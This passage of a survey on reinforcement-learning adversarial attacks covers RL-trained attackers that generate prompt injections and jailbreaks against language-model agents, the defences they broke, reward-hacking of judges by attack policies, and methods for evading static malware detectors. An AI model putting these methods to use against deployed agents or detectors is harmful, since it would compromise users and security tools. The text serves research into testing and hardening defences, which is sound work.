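The form of the features may also help TIRBA. G²A2C rounds each word's value to 0 or 1, but TIRBA's formula gives values in between, and Lan and Yuan don't describe a rounding step. If the victim model receives the fractional values, TIRBA can propose fake papers that G²A2C can't, but a defender could recognise them at once because real papers in Cora have only 0s and 1s.

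Lan and Yuan removed three components of TIRBA one at a time on Cora and Citeseer. Removing the hint about the second most likely class weakened the attack more than removing the exchange of information about the target or the redesigned critic. They didn't test the attack without its edge policy. When they raised the edge budget on Cora and Pubmed, the share of errors rose and then levelled off, but they didn't compare the learned edges with extra edges placed at random.

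## How is reinforcement learning used to attack language models?

Early attacks on text made small edits to change the output of a classifier, such as one that labels film reviews positive or negative. The attacker replaced words with near-synonyms until the label changed. This can be framed as a Markov decision process in which the state is the current sentence, an action picks a word and its replacement, and the reward is the fall in the probability of the correct label. A 20-word sentence with ten possible replacements for each word has only 200 single swaps but $11^{20}$, or about $7 \times 10^{20}$, possible versions. An attacker could also search without learning, by deleting each word in turn to see which ones most affect the classifier's output (20 queries) and then trying replacements for those first.

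The victim model is now more often a language model, which writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The answer is open-ended and has no true label to compare it with, so a judge, which may be another model or a short program, has to decide whether it counts as a failure. The attacker usually writes new text instead of editing an existing input, so there is no edit to measure with a norm. Developers call this testing red teaming when they do it to find a model's faults before someone else does.

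### Tokens, prompts and turns

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent will read while working for someone else, such as a web page or an email. *Learning to Inject* (2026) formulates this as a Markov decision process with the state

$$s_t = (g, c, a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}),$$

where $g$ is the attacker's goal, $c$ describes the user's task, and $a_1, \dots, a_{t-1}$ are the tokens written so far. The attacker is itself a language model, and its action is the next token. The reward comes only when the text is complete and the victim model has read it.

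A text of 50 tokens therefore takes 50 decisions but only one query. The victim model doesn't respond until the text is finished, so the attacker could equally treat the whole text as a single action, as with the twelve coordinates in PatchAttack. If the attacker can see the victim model's reply and write again, the best second message depends on that reply. The attack then becomes a real sequence of decisions, in which each action is a message or a conversational turn.

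The reward in *Learning to Inject* depends on whether the agent carried out the injected action and whether it still completed the user's original task. A company testing its own agent would know whether the original task was completed, but an outside attacker rarely would.

### The first experiments, and a policy stuck on one word

In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) wanted test questions that a real user might ask, whereas earlier attacks on text often produced arbitrary-looking changes or unreadable strings. The victim model was a chatbot with 280 billion parameters, and the attacker started from the same underlying language model. A smaller model, trained to recognise offensive language, acted as the judge.

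They began without any training. They asked the attacker model for a list of questions, sampled 500,000 different ones and put them to the chatbot. It gave offensive replies to 3.7%, or 18,444 questions. They then fine-tuned the attacker on the questions that had worked and continued with an actor-critic method. If $q$ is the judge's probability that the reply is offensive, the reward was

$$r = -\log(1-q),$$

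with a fixed reward of −3 for any text that wasn't a question. A second term in the loss penalised the policy for moving away from the fine-tuned model it had started from. Perez and colleagues tried three weights for this penalty. With the lowest, 0.3, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". With the highest, 0.4, the questions were about as varied, and about as effective, as a set written by paid human testers.

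Other researchers saw the same thing in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023). When they removed a term that rewarded variety within each batch, their attacker produced only a very narrow set of prompts.

The collapse follows from the objective. Let $R(x)$ be the average reward for prompt $x$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model that training started from. The usual objective is

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}[R(x)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

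where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. Without the penalty, the best policy is to write the single highest-scoring prompt every time. With it, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\, e^{R(x)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.001$, if one prompt scores 0.01 higher than another, its probability relative to the other grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Training usually stops well short of this solution but moves toward it. A larger $\beta$ preserves variety, but it does so by keeping the attacker close to a model that wasn't good at attacking.

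An attack success rate of 40% is much less useful than it sounds if the tester wants to find many different faults and most of the successes are versions of one question.

### Paying the attacker for novelty

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, pointed out that neither the reward nor the penalty gives the policy any reason to try something new. They borrowed an idea from reinforcement learning in video games and robotics, where agents receive extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Their objective is

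$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\Big[R(y) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x \mid z) + \sum_i \lambda_i B_i(x)\Big],$$

where $z$ is the text that the attacker model receives as its own prompt, $x$ is the prompt it writes and $y$ is the victim model's reply. The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. The two novelty rewards $B_i$ compare $x$ with $\mathcal{X}$, the collection of all prompts written so far in training:

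$$B_{\text{SelfBLEU}}(x) = -\sum_{n} \mathrm{SelfBLEU}_{\mathcal{X}}(x,n), \qquad B_{\text{Cos}}(x) = -\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big).$$

SelfBLEU measures how many runs of $n$ words a prompt shares with earlier ones. The function $\phi$ turns a sentence into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, so the second reward is low when the attacker rephrases an old idea. Hong and colleagues give both novelty rewards a weight of 1 because they have the same range as $R$. A sum over tens of thousands of prompts would not have that range, so the sum over $\mathcal{X}$ is probably an average in the code.

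Suppose a familiar prompt scores 0.9 with the judge but has a similarity of 0.8 to earlier prompts, while a new one scores 0.6 with a similarity of 0.2. A single novelty reward with weight 1 subtracts the similarity from the score, so the familiar prompt's reward is 0.1 and the new prompt's is 0.4. Each repetition lowers the familiar prompt's reward further. The entropy bonus can't do this because it doesn't take earlier prompts into account, so a policy can be quite random and still keep drawing from the same small set of prompts.

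Hong and colleagues used PPO to train the attacker, GPT-2 with 137 million parameters, and ran each method with three random seeds. The attacker wrote 100,000 prompts in a test where the victim model continued a film review, and 40,000 in tests where it followed instructions. On film reviews, the novelty rewards made the prompts more varied without making them less effective. Against two instruction-following models, GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, they made the prompts both more varied and more effective, presumably because toxic replies were harder to find there and wider exploration helped. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a language model's choices more random, produced less variety than the novelty rewards, even at a temperature of 2.0.

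Some of this advantage comes from the choice of measure. Hong and colleagues scored variety by SelfBLEU and by distances between sentence embeddings, the same kinds of quantity they had rewarded. They also counted every prompt written during training, not just those from the final policy. That is sensible, because the method is meant to produce a collection of prompts, and the policy has to keep changing, so no version of it is really final.

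Two attack messages with no phrase in common can rely on the same weakness, and fixing that weakness would stop both. Yet *PIPETTE* (2026) notes that recent attackers still counter repetition by regularising differences in surface text. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) tracks the distribution of attacks alongside the success rate, which would at least show when an attacker's range is narrowing.

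### Learning when almost every attempt fails

Most recent attackers use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient method that needs no critic. For each task, the attacker writes a group of $K$ prompts and compares their rewards with one another. The advantage of prompt $i$, which determines how strongly training reinforces it, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma_r + \epsilon},$$

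where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. If one prompt in ten succeeds and earns a reward of 1, its advantage is 3, and each of the nine failures gets −0.33.

If all ten fail, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) calls a group informative if it contains at least one success and one failure. With a success probability of $s$ per prompt, the chance of that is

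$$1 - (1-s)^K - s^K.$$

If an attacker succeeds once in a thousand tries, only about 1% of groups of ten tries are informative. Training against a well-defended model starts in this situation. *Climbing the Hill* reports that existing methods can't start learning against frontier models, and it uses a curriculum to address this.

Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *PISmith*, describe what happens when successes are rare but do occur. The policy fixes on the few prompts that happened to work, its output becomes repetitive, and it stops exploring before it has found anything broadly useful. Their attack adds an entropy bonus that switches on only when the policy's entropy falls below a cap and grows when rewards are low. (A permanent bonus would turn the prompts into gibberish.) It also multiplies the advantage of successful prompts by

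$$\gamma(\bar r) = 1 + (\gamma_{\max}-1)\,\frac{\tau - \bar r}{\tau} \quad \text{when } \bar r < \tau,$$

where $\tau$ is a threshold and $\gamma_{\max}$ is, for example, 5. In the group above, the nine failures together carry exactly as much weight as the one success. With a multiplier of 4, the success counts for 12 and the failures still count for 3. The idea is that a failure rules out one wording, while a success reveals an actual weakness.

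Yin and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 100 examples from one question-answering dataset and tested it on 13 benchmarks, with ten candidate prompts per test case. They report that PISmith had higher success rates than seven other attacks, including ordinary GRPO and RL-Hammer, which also trains against an undefended model to make rewards less sparse. The reinforcement learning methods all used the same starting model and training data, so comparisons between them isolate the effect of the training method. The comparison with search-based attacks is less controlled, because those attacks search separately for each input, while PISmith has already used queries in training.

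### Testing defences and agents since 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, for most of which the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. They used reinforcement learning against four of the defences, and search, gradients or human testers against others.

The learning attacker works in sessions of five rounds. In each round, it proposes a text, receives the victim model's output and a score, and revises the text. It runs 32 sessions for each input, or 160 queries, not counting any repetition during training. GRPO updates the attacker's policy across these sessions. The attacker also receives a description of how each defence works. The score depends on the probability that the victim model assigns to the attacker's target text, so the attack needs access to those probabilities as well as the model's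 written answers.

The attack succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, a protective prompt, and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which modifies the model through training. Both tests used HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. The attack also succeeded in every case tested against StruQ, a model trained to ignore injected instructions. Against Data Sentinel, another defence against prompt injection, the attacker's scores stayed low early in training, then rose quickly once it had found a few partial successes.

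These results are strong evidence about the defences but weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because Nasr and colleagues chose whichever attack they expected to work best on each defence and deliberately set no limit on computing. RPO was the only defence tested against both reinforcement learning and another automated attack, a gradient method that succeeded 96% of the time. They ran their search attack, in which a language model with fixed weights rewrites the most promising earlier attempts, on a separate set of defences, and it succeeded more than 90% of the time against many of them. On 29 scenarios, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time with up to 800 queries each, while human competitors collectively succeeded on all 29. The best individual who tried every scenario had a 75% success rate.

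Laboratories now train such attackers for their own products. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using one to find weaknesses in a browser agent before outsiders do. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, describe training an attacker with about as much computing power as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

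GPT-Red may change only one tool response or a set of unprivileged files that the victim agent reads. It can test drafts on the victim model and use the results to revise them before submitting a final version. If the final version breaks the rules, the reward is zero. Otherwise, GPT-Red earns a reward when the attack achieves its goal, and the victim model earns one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. Both models learn at the same time, which Wallace and colleagues call self-play.

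Self-play also helped them prevent collapse. An attacker facing a single victim model often settled on a narrow class of attacks. When there were many victims with different weaknesses, no one attack worked on all of them, so the attacker had to find out which model it was facing. In an early run against nine fixed models, attacks that succeeded on one did not always succeed on the other eight. Using many victims rewards variety in the weaknesses that attacks exploit, whereas the rewards used by Hong and colleagues depend on how the text reads.

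OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In a later exercise on scenarios from a public competition, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 in fewer than 4% of attempts. Although the scenarios were new to GPT-5.6, it had already trained on GPT-Red's methods, so a different attacker might succeed more often.

### When the judge is wrong

An image attack succeeds if the predicted class changes, which anyone can check. Whether a reply is toxic or harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers often use the same model to supply the reward and to measure the final result. The policy then learns to produce whatever that model scores highly, even when the score is wrong. Perez and colleagues' reward, $-\log(1-q)$, makes this worse because it keeps growing as $q$, the scoring model's probability that a reply is offensive, approaches 1. A reply at $q = 0.99$ gets twice the reward of one at 0.90,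 though both are probably offensive.

In their best-known result, Hong and colleagues attacked LLaMA2-7b-chat, a model trained to avoid toxic replies, and found 196 prompts that led to replies their classifier rated as toxic. The replies in the main text's four examples are polite and somewhat confused. The classifier gives a 94% probability of being toxic to one of them, which explains that a language model can't realistically become a doctor. The attacker may have found a weakness in the classifier more than in LLaMA2.

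They also asked 16 people to provoke toxic replies from the same model. None of the 100 prompts these people wrote scored above 0.5, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the automated method is strong. But if the automated attacker wrote 40,000 prompts, as in their other tests of this kind, its success rate was about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 prompts would produce no success about 60% of the time. The people were also trying to get replies that were actually toxic, which is harder than getting a high score.

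Nasr and colleagues caught a similar problem in their own work. Against the StruQ defence, the attacker had to make the victim model produce a certain phrase, and it raised its score by repeating a string many times. Language models tend to continue repetitions, so the higher score was not evidence of a weakness in the defence. They checked all their attacks by hand to make sure no reported success exploited the scoring.

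With agents, a program can often replace the judge, because it can check whether, for example, an email was sent. This removes most of the guesswork, but Wallace and colleagues found attackers exploiting ambiguous rules. For example, when a model was told to avoid Unicode symbols, the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the automatic check counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Even their test of GPT-5.6 on attacks written by people recorded one success that turned out to be a grading error.

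The judge's errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly accepts a fraction $f$ of failed attempts, independently each time, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ failed attempts is $1-(1-f)^N$. At $f = 1\%$, that is 10% after ten attempts and 80% after 160. An error rate that hardly matters for single attempts can therefore account for most of the reported successes when the attacker keeps the best of many. It would help to check the successes with a second judge that was not used in training, and to have people read a random sample of them.

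### Sampling many times from an untrained attacker

A language model can write plausible attacks before any reinforcement learning, so an attacker can keep asking it for more. The chance of at least one real success grows with repeated attempts, as does the chance of at least one error by the judge. If attempts are independent, an attacker that succeeds 10% of the time has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts.

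In Perez and colleagues' experiments, the untrained attacker needed about 27 questions for each offensive reply, and the trained one needed about 2.5. Training reduces the number of queries per success by about 24.5, so an attacker that uses $T$ queries in training needs $T/24.5$ successes to make up for them. If training took 100,000 queries, that would be about 4,100 successes. A tester who wanted only a few hundred examples would then need fewer queries without training, and would get more varied examples.

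The calculation is more complicated when goals differ in difficulty. Suppose the untrained attacker succeeds 20% of the time on half the goals and never on the rest. Its average is again 10%, but ten attempts per goal now give a success rate of 45%, and no number of attempts gives more than 50%. Reinforcement learning could raise the 20% to 90% without solving a single new goal. The trained attacker would then succeed more than four times as often with one attempt per goal, but with enough attempts both attackers would reach about 50%. Researchers can tell whether training solved new goals or only made success more reliable on the old ones only by plotting success against the number of attempts for both attackers.

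GRPO may well favour this outcome, because a goal on which every attempt fails provides no training signal. Any progress on such a goal has to carry over from easier ones.

In *GPT-Red*, Wallace and colleagues compared two ways of using an attacker with frozen weights. One made $N$ independent attempts, and the other made $N$ attempts in sequence, seeing the result of each before writing the next. With the same number of queries, the sequential attacker succeeded more often, and its lead grew as the number of queries increased. Sequential attempts are therefore a stronger untrained baseline than independent sampling. An attacker like Nasr and colleagues', which revises its text over five rounds, should be compared with an untrained attacker that also gets five rounds.

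They then compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5, the model it started from, giving both the same tools. On the competition scenarios, GPT-Red succeeded more often with the same number of queries. On ten tasks that required extracting data from a coding agent, with three runs per attacker, the two made similar progress on the easier tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones. One would expect this if training had added some new ability as well as making existing successes more frequent. However, GPT-5.5 is a production model, and its safety training may have weakened the attacks it wrote, which would confound the comparison.

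Comparing attackers at an equal number of test-time queries also leaves out the cost of training, which for GPT-Red was enormous. OpenAI can spread that cost over every model it tests. *Agent Against Agent* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) argues that attackers trained by reinforcement learning often work poorly on new victim models, which would make the cost harder to spread. The paper's alternative, PIMiner, builds a written library of strategies from earlier attacks and applies it to a new model without further training. With about ten queries per test case on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks, PIMiner succeeded 86.7% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro, 53.3% against GPT-5.1 and 40.0% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

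## Does the order of the steps matter?

An attacker that reads each of a chatbot's replies before writing its next message has a good reason to work in steps. Researchers describe many other attacks as Markov decision processes, but an attack can be described that way even if its steps don't depend on one another.

Steps can depend on one another in two ways. An early change may be worthwhile only because of what it makes possible later, so the agent has to plan. Or the victim model's output after each change may help the attacker choose the next one, which takes feedback but no planning. Square Attack, for example, uses feedback to decide which squares to keep, without planning ahead. Whether these attacks involve planning matters because planning is the main advantage of reinforcement learning over simpler methods.

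### Only the end point counts

Write $\phi_t = \log f_y(x_t)$ for the log probability of the true class after $t$ steps. In RL Max Loss, the pixel attack of Domico and colleagues, the reward for each step is $\phi_t - \phi_{t+1}$. Over an attack of $T$ steps, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (\phi_t - \phi_{t+1}) = (\phi_0 - \phi_1) + (\phi_1 - \phi_2) + \dots + (\phi_{T-1} - \phi_T) = \phi_0 - \phi_T.$$

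The intermediate values cancel, as they did in the horse example, so two attacks that end at the same image earn the same total. This holds for any reward that equals the change in a score from one step to the next, with or without the logarithm.

Discounting breaks the cancellation. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the return becomes

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t(\phi_t - \phi_{t+1}) = \phi_0 - \Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\phi_t + \gamma^{T-1}\phi_T\Big].$$

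The weights inside the brackets add up to 1, so the agent is now lowering a weighted average of the log probability over the whole attack rather than only its final value. An early drop lowers more of the terms in that average, which favors faster attacks.

At $\gamma = 0.99$, the final image has a weight of 37% in a 100-step attack but only about 5% in a 300-step attack, which is roughly the length of Domico and colleagues' successful attacks. In an attack that long, the return depends mostly on how fast the probability falls and very little on the image that finally fools the model. An attacker could avoid this by using the reward $\phi_t - \gamma\phi_{t+1}$, because its discounted sum is $\phi_0 - \gamma^T\phi_T$, which depends only on the end point and the number of steps.

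The rule for ending an episode also matters. A limit on the number of steps penalises slow policies, because the episode ends before they earn the reward for lowering the true class's probability further. Stopping at the first success can favour slow policies if success earns no bonus. Suppose the true class starts with a probability of 0.90 and the attack succeeds when this reaches 0.45, for a total reward of 0.69. If the agent spread the lost probability over many wrong classes instead, the true class could stay on top until it had fallen to 0.20, and the agent would earn 1.50. Without discounting, the reward would favour this slower route. A discounted bonus for success helps counter this, because each step of delay reduces the bonus.

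### What greedy acceptance rules out

Like Square Attack, RL Max Loss keeps a change only if it helps immediately. The probability of the true class can therefore never rise, and the policy only decides which change to test. I think "greedy search with a learned proposal rule" describes the method better than "planning".

Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.60. Change A alone would raise it to 0.65 and change B alone to 0.62, but the two together would lower it to 0.20. The rule rejects each change on its own, so an agent that proposes them separately never reaches 0.20.

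Without the rule, change A would give the agent a reward of $\log(0.60/0.65) \approx -0.08$, and change B would then give it $\log(0.65/0.20) \approx 1.18$. The discounted total is positive for any discount factor above about 0.07. The obstacle is therefore the acceptance rule, not short-sightedness, and more training wouldn't remove it.

The attack could still succeed if A and B fitted into a single action. Domico and colleagues compared actions that change between one and ten pixel values and settled on five, so a pair that needs no more than five values would fit, but the policy would have to propose both changes together. The random walk of Fawzi and Frossard can instead accept A and B separately. If the covered area stays the same, it would accept A with a probability of $0.35/0.40$, or seven times out of eight, and would then always accept B.

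Such pairs may be rare among small pixel changes, because a classifier's output is often roughly linear close to the original image. The rule also protects the agent from its bad proposals early in training. But Domico and colleagues didn't test the agent without the rule, so we can't tell from their results how much it hurts the agent's performance.

The rule still allows some planning ahead. For example, change C might lower the probability from 0.60 to 0.50 but allow no further drop, while change D lowers it only to 0.55 but makes a later drop to 0.10 possible. If the budget allows only one of these routes, an agent that plans ahead should choose D. The rule permits this choice because D also lowers the probability immediately.

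The perturbation budget can also make the order matter. Once the perturbation in RL Max Loss has reached its limit of 0.3, a full-sized change to five new values would take it to about 0.32, so the projection shrinks the whole perturbation by 6%. After 11 more such changes, an old change has lost about half its size. Because the latest changes are always shrunk the least, the same changes in another order would produce a somewhat different image.

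### Sorting the attacks

In Krone and colleagues' RIBA, every episode lasts one step, so there is nothing to put in order. PatchAttack looks more sequential because its agent chooses twelve coordinates one after another, but the victim model gives no answer until all twelve are in place. Any probability distribution over the coordinates factorises in any order:

$$\pi(a_1,\dots,a_{12}) = \prod_{t=1}^{12}\pi(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1}) = \prod_{t=1}^{12}\pi(a_t \mid a_{t+1},\dots,a_{12}).$$

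An agent could start with the last coordinate and, in principle, learn the same attack. One order may be easier to learn than another, but that would be because of the network, not the attack. The same is true of the order in which an agent chooses the tokens of a prompt injection, if the victim model reads the injection only once.

Planning is easier to justify in graph attacks. In G²A2C, the features of a fake node bring no reward until the node has an edge, so an agent that maximized only the immediate reward would have no reason to choose good features. But with one node and one edge, the attacker makes only two decisions before the victim model responds, and could treat them as a single action. TIRBA's mandatory edge removes the delay between choosing features and receiving a reward when there is only one edge. Planning may matter more with several nodes and edges, because the best features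 for a new node may depend on how the victim model responded to the earlier ones.

Even a long series of rewarded steps may need no planning. G²-SNIA did little better than a greedy method that used gradients to choose each next word, so finding good features for that task apparently doesn't require many choices that are worse in the short term but pay off later.

### The evidence from malware

Malware detection offers a more direct test of whether order matters, because researchers have attacked detectors both with agents that choose a sequence of steps and with a method that ignores the sequence. A static detector labels a program file malicious or benign without running it. One wrong byte may stop the program from working, so the attack picks from a list of ready-made changes that should leave the program's behaviour unchanged.

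*Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) introduced the multi-step agent for this problem. The agent plays repeated games against the detector to learn which sequences of changes are likely to succeed, and can then apply its policy to files it hasn't seen. It needs only the detector's label. After the detector was retrained on altered ransomware, a new attack succeeded on 8% of files instead of 12%.

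*MAB-MALWARE* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) argued that treating the attack as a sequence makes it needlessly hard to learn. Most of the available changes produce the same file in any order. With ten kinds of change and ten steps, there are ten billion sequences but only 92,378 combinations when order is ignored. When Song and colleagues removed the unnecessary changes from a successful attack, usually only one or two remained.

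Their method is a multi-armed bandit, which repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success. Each option $m$ is a kind of change together with the content it uses, and its chance of success $\theta_m$ has the distribution

$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_m, \beta_m), \qquad \mathbb{E}[\theta_m] = \frac{\alpha_m}{\alpha_m+\beta_m}.$$

$\alpha_m$ and $\beta_m$ both start at 1. The attack picks an option by Thompson sampling, as PatchBandit does, then applies it and queries the detector. A failure adds 1 to $\beta_m$. After a success, the attack removes the changes one by one to see which were necessary, and adds 1 to $\alpha_m$ only for those. An option with three successes and nine failures has an expected chance of success of $4/14$, or 29%. An untried option has an expected chance of 50%, so the attack soon tries it.

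The bandit has no state, so its choice doesn't depend on the file or on the changes already made to it. The attack still applies several changes in a row if the detector keeps catching the file, and it keeps them even when they haven't helped yet. It could therefore apply A and then B in the earlier example, which RL Max Loss can't do in separate steps. In this respect the bandit is less greedy than RL Max Loss, even though RL Max Loss models sequences and the bandit doesn't.

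Song and colleagues tested the attack on 5,000 malware files. It succeeded on 97.7% of the files originally detected by MalConv, a neural network, and 74.4% of those detected by EMBER, which is based on decision trees. A genetic algorithm with the same label-only access reached 63.6% and 50.0%. Gym-Malware, the framework Anderson and colleagues released, did worst. Its success rate was almost the same whether its Q-learning agent chose the changes or they were picked at random.

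It would be wrong to credit the whole improvement to dropping the state, because several other things changed at the same time:

- The frameworks had different lists of changes, so their search spaces differed.
- MAB-Malware reused content that had worked on earlier files, while the other frameworks mostly started again with random content.
- It gave credit only to the changes that a success needed. Gym-Malware rewarded the whole sequence, including steps that had done nothing.
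- Its changes broke fewer programs. In a check on 50 malware files, 96% of the altered files behaved as before, compared with 37% for Gym-Malware.

A further experiment provides better evidence because it gave every method MAB-Malware's list of changes. The bandit did much better than random choice, while a tree search that looked ahead through possible sequences barely improved on random choice. However, only the bandit had the memory for content and the selective credit, and a tree search with both might have done well. The bandit's advantage over random choice was also much smaller against three commercial antivirus products, at 8% to 9% for two of them and almost nothing by the end for the third.

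Kozák, Jureček and colleagues (2023) obtained a better result for multi-step agents in *Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware*. They trained an agent with PPO against a decision-tree detector and compared it with random choice from the same ten changes. With up to 50 changes per file, the agent succeeded on 53.8% of test files and random choice on 36.9%, so an agent of this kind can learn something useful. MAB-Malware succeeded on 76.1% of files against the same detector, though again with its own list of changes.

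The discount factors suggest that the PPO agent wasn't learning long plans. Kozák and colleagues tried several values, and their PPO agent did best at 0.5, where a reward five steps away counts for only 3% of its value. Their Q-learning agent did best at 0.75. *REPLICANT* (2026) lists a tuned value of 0.854 for MEME, one of several older malware agents it runs as baselines. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts for 21%. All three values are well below the 0.99 that Domico and colleagues use. But a low discount factor also makes returns less noisy, so it may help an agent learn even in a problem where planning would eventually improve the results.

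In this setting, another step is often just another try with new random content, so a long episode doesn't imply a long plan. This may explain why the limit is 50 changes when one or two are usually enough.

### When the victim acts over time

The order of steps matters much more when the victim model is itself an agent, such as one that plays a video game or drives a car. The attacker alters what the agent observes, and the agent's resulting action changes what happens next. If a perturbation makes a car turn too early, the attacker can't undo the turn and try a different perturbation, as an image attacker can by going back to the original photograph.

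Yu and Sun, in *Natural Black-Box Adversarial Examples against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, name this effect on later states as the biggest difference from image classification. Their attack, advRL-GAN, trains one agent against another. At each step, the attacking agent turns the current observation into a list of features and perturbs them, and a generator network turns the result back into a natural-looking image. The victim model then chooses an action. If the environment gives the victim model a reward of $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$, the attacker's return is

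$$-\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

This sum generally doesn't reduce to the difference between the first and last states, even with $\gamma = 1$, because the victim model can gain or lose points at every step. An attack that puts the victim in a losing position early does more damage than one that reaches the same position at the end.

The attacker must also choose when to attack. Suppose the attacker can disturb only one observation. Disturbing the current one would lower the victim model's score by one point, but waiting until the car reaches a bend would lower it by ten. An attacker who maximised immediate damage would attack now and miss the chance to do more. Yu and Sun describe earlier attacks that use hand-written rules to decide when to attack, such as attacking only when the victim model predicts a high return or rates one action much higher than another.

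He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish attacks based only on the current step from attacks that account for future rewards. They argue that the second kind still connects each perturbation too weakly to the previous ones. Their attack uses both a transformer that processes histories of several lengths and estimates of how much each perturbation will reduce the victim model's future rewards. They report an improvement of about 3% over existing reward-based attacks in tests that include Atari games and simulated football.

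That figure covers the whole method, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of linking perturbations. In theory, that benefit could be zero. If the current state contains everything relevant, the victim model has no memory and the budget applies to each step separately, then the attacker can choose the best perturbation from the current state alone, though it still has to consider the effect on future steps. Information about earlier steps can help when the attacker sees only part of the state, or when the victim model's output depends on earlier observations.

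### How to test for planning

A few simple ablations, which remove one part of the method and compare the results, would show how much an attack on a classifier gains from working in sequence.

Shuffling the steps is the least resource-intensive way to test whether their order matters. After a successful attack, the researcher applies the accepted changes to the original input in a random order, without the acceptance rule, and queries the victim model once at the end. If the result nearly always fools the model, the order mattered little. Changes that simply add up give the same result in any order, so the test is only informative when overlaps, clipping or a projection could make the order matter. Shuffling also makes no sense when the steps are the words of a prompt.

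A more demanding test is to retrain the agent with $\gamma = 0$, so that it maximizes only the next reward. If it does as well as the original with the same number of queries, the original wasn't benefiting from planning. The researcher should tune the learning rate again for each discount factor. In a graph attack like G²A2C, adding a node and its first edge would have to count as one step. Training RL Max Loss without its acceptance rule, at several discount factors, would also be useful, because the rule may hide any benefit of accepting a temporary setback.

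A one-step version would measure the value of feedback. Its policy receives only the clean input and proposes a complete perturbation. With a budget of 300 queries, it makes up to 300 separate proposals, while the ordinary agent makes up to 300 successive changes. If the one-step version does worse than the ordinary agent but the agent with $\gamma = 0$ doesn't, then the attack needs feedback but not planning. For malware, the useful experiment would instead give MAB-Malware's bandit a description of the file and the changes made so far, while keeping its list of possible changes, its reuse of content and its credit rule the same.

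A study of whether planning matters should include a case where it clearly does, to check that the tests can detect it. One suitable case is an attack on a game-playing agent in which the attacker can make only a few perturbations. If setting the discount factor to zero didn't weaken the attacker there, a similar result on images would be very weak evidence that planning doesn't matter for them.

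## Does the strength come from the learning or from the search space?

A new attack based on reinforcement learning usually replaces a hand-designed search with an agent and also changes the set of alterations available. If the new attack beats an older heuristic, the improvement may come from the agent. It may also come from a better set of alterations, which the older heuristic might have used just as well.

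### Four attacks instead of two

Telling the two explanations apart takes four attacks. Let $S_{ab}$ be the success rate of an attack, where $a$ is 1 if the attack learns and 0 if it doesn't, and $b$ is 1 for the new search space and 0 for the old one. A typical paper compares only the old heuristic, $S_{00}$, with the new agent, $S_{11}$. The difference between them splits into two parts:

$$S_{11} - S_{00} = (S_{01} - S_{00}) + (S_{11} - S_{01}).$$

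The first bracket measures what the new search space adds without learning, and the second measures what learning adds in that space. Calculating either one requires $S_{01}$, the old heuristic with the new set of alterations. The fourth attack, $S_{10}$, puts an agent in the old search space to show whether learning helps about equally in both spaces or mainly in one.

Yang and colleagues tested all four combinations of search method and search space for PatchAttack, in which an agent chooses where to put patches on an image. The heuristic is Metropolis-Hastings sampling, the random walk that Fawzi and Frossard used. The old search space allows three plain rectangles, here of any colour, and the new one allows up to ten textured squares, each covering 4% of the image. The table gives the success rate, mean area covered and mean number of queries for targeted attacks on ResNet-50, with up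 to 50,000 queries per image.

| | Plain coloured rectangles | Textured squares |
|---|---|---|
| Metropolis-Hastings | 24.8% / 69.6% / 50,000 | 99.8% / 10.9% / 14,345 |
| Trained agents | 25.9% / 18.5% / 28,361 | 99.7% / 10.0% / 8,643 |

Switching from plain rectangles to textured squares raises the success rate by 75 points for the sampler and 74 points for the agents. Learning adds only 1.1 points with plain rectangles, which is 11 images out of 1,000 and could easily be chance. With textured squares, the agents succeed on one fewer image than the sampler. Yang and colleagues also credit the improved search space for the similar success rates and areas.

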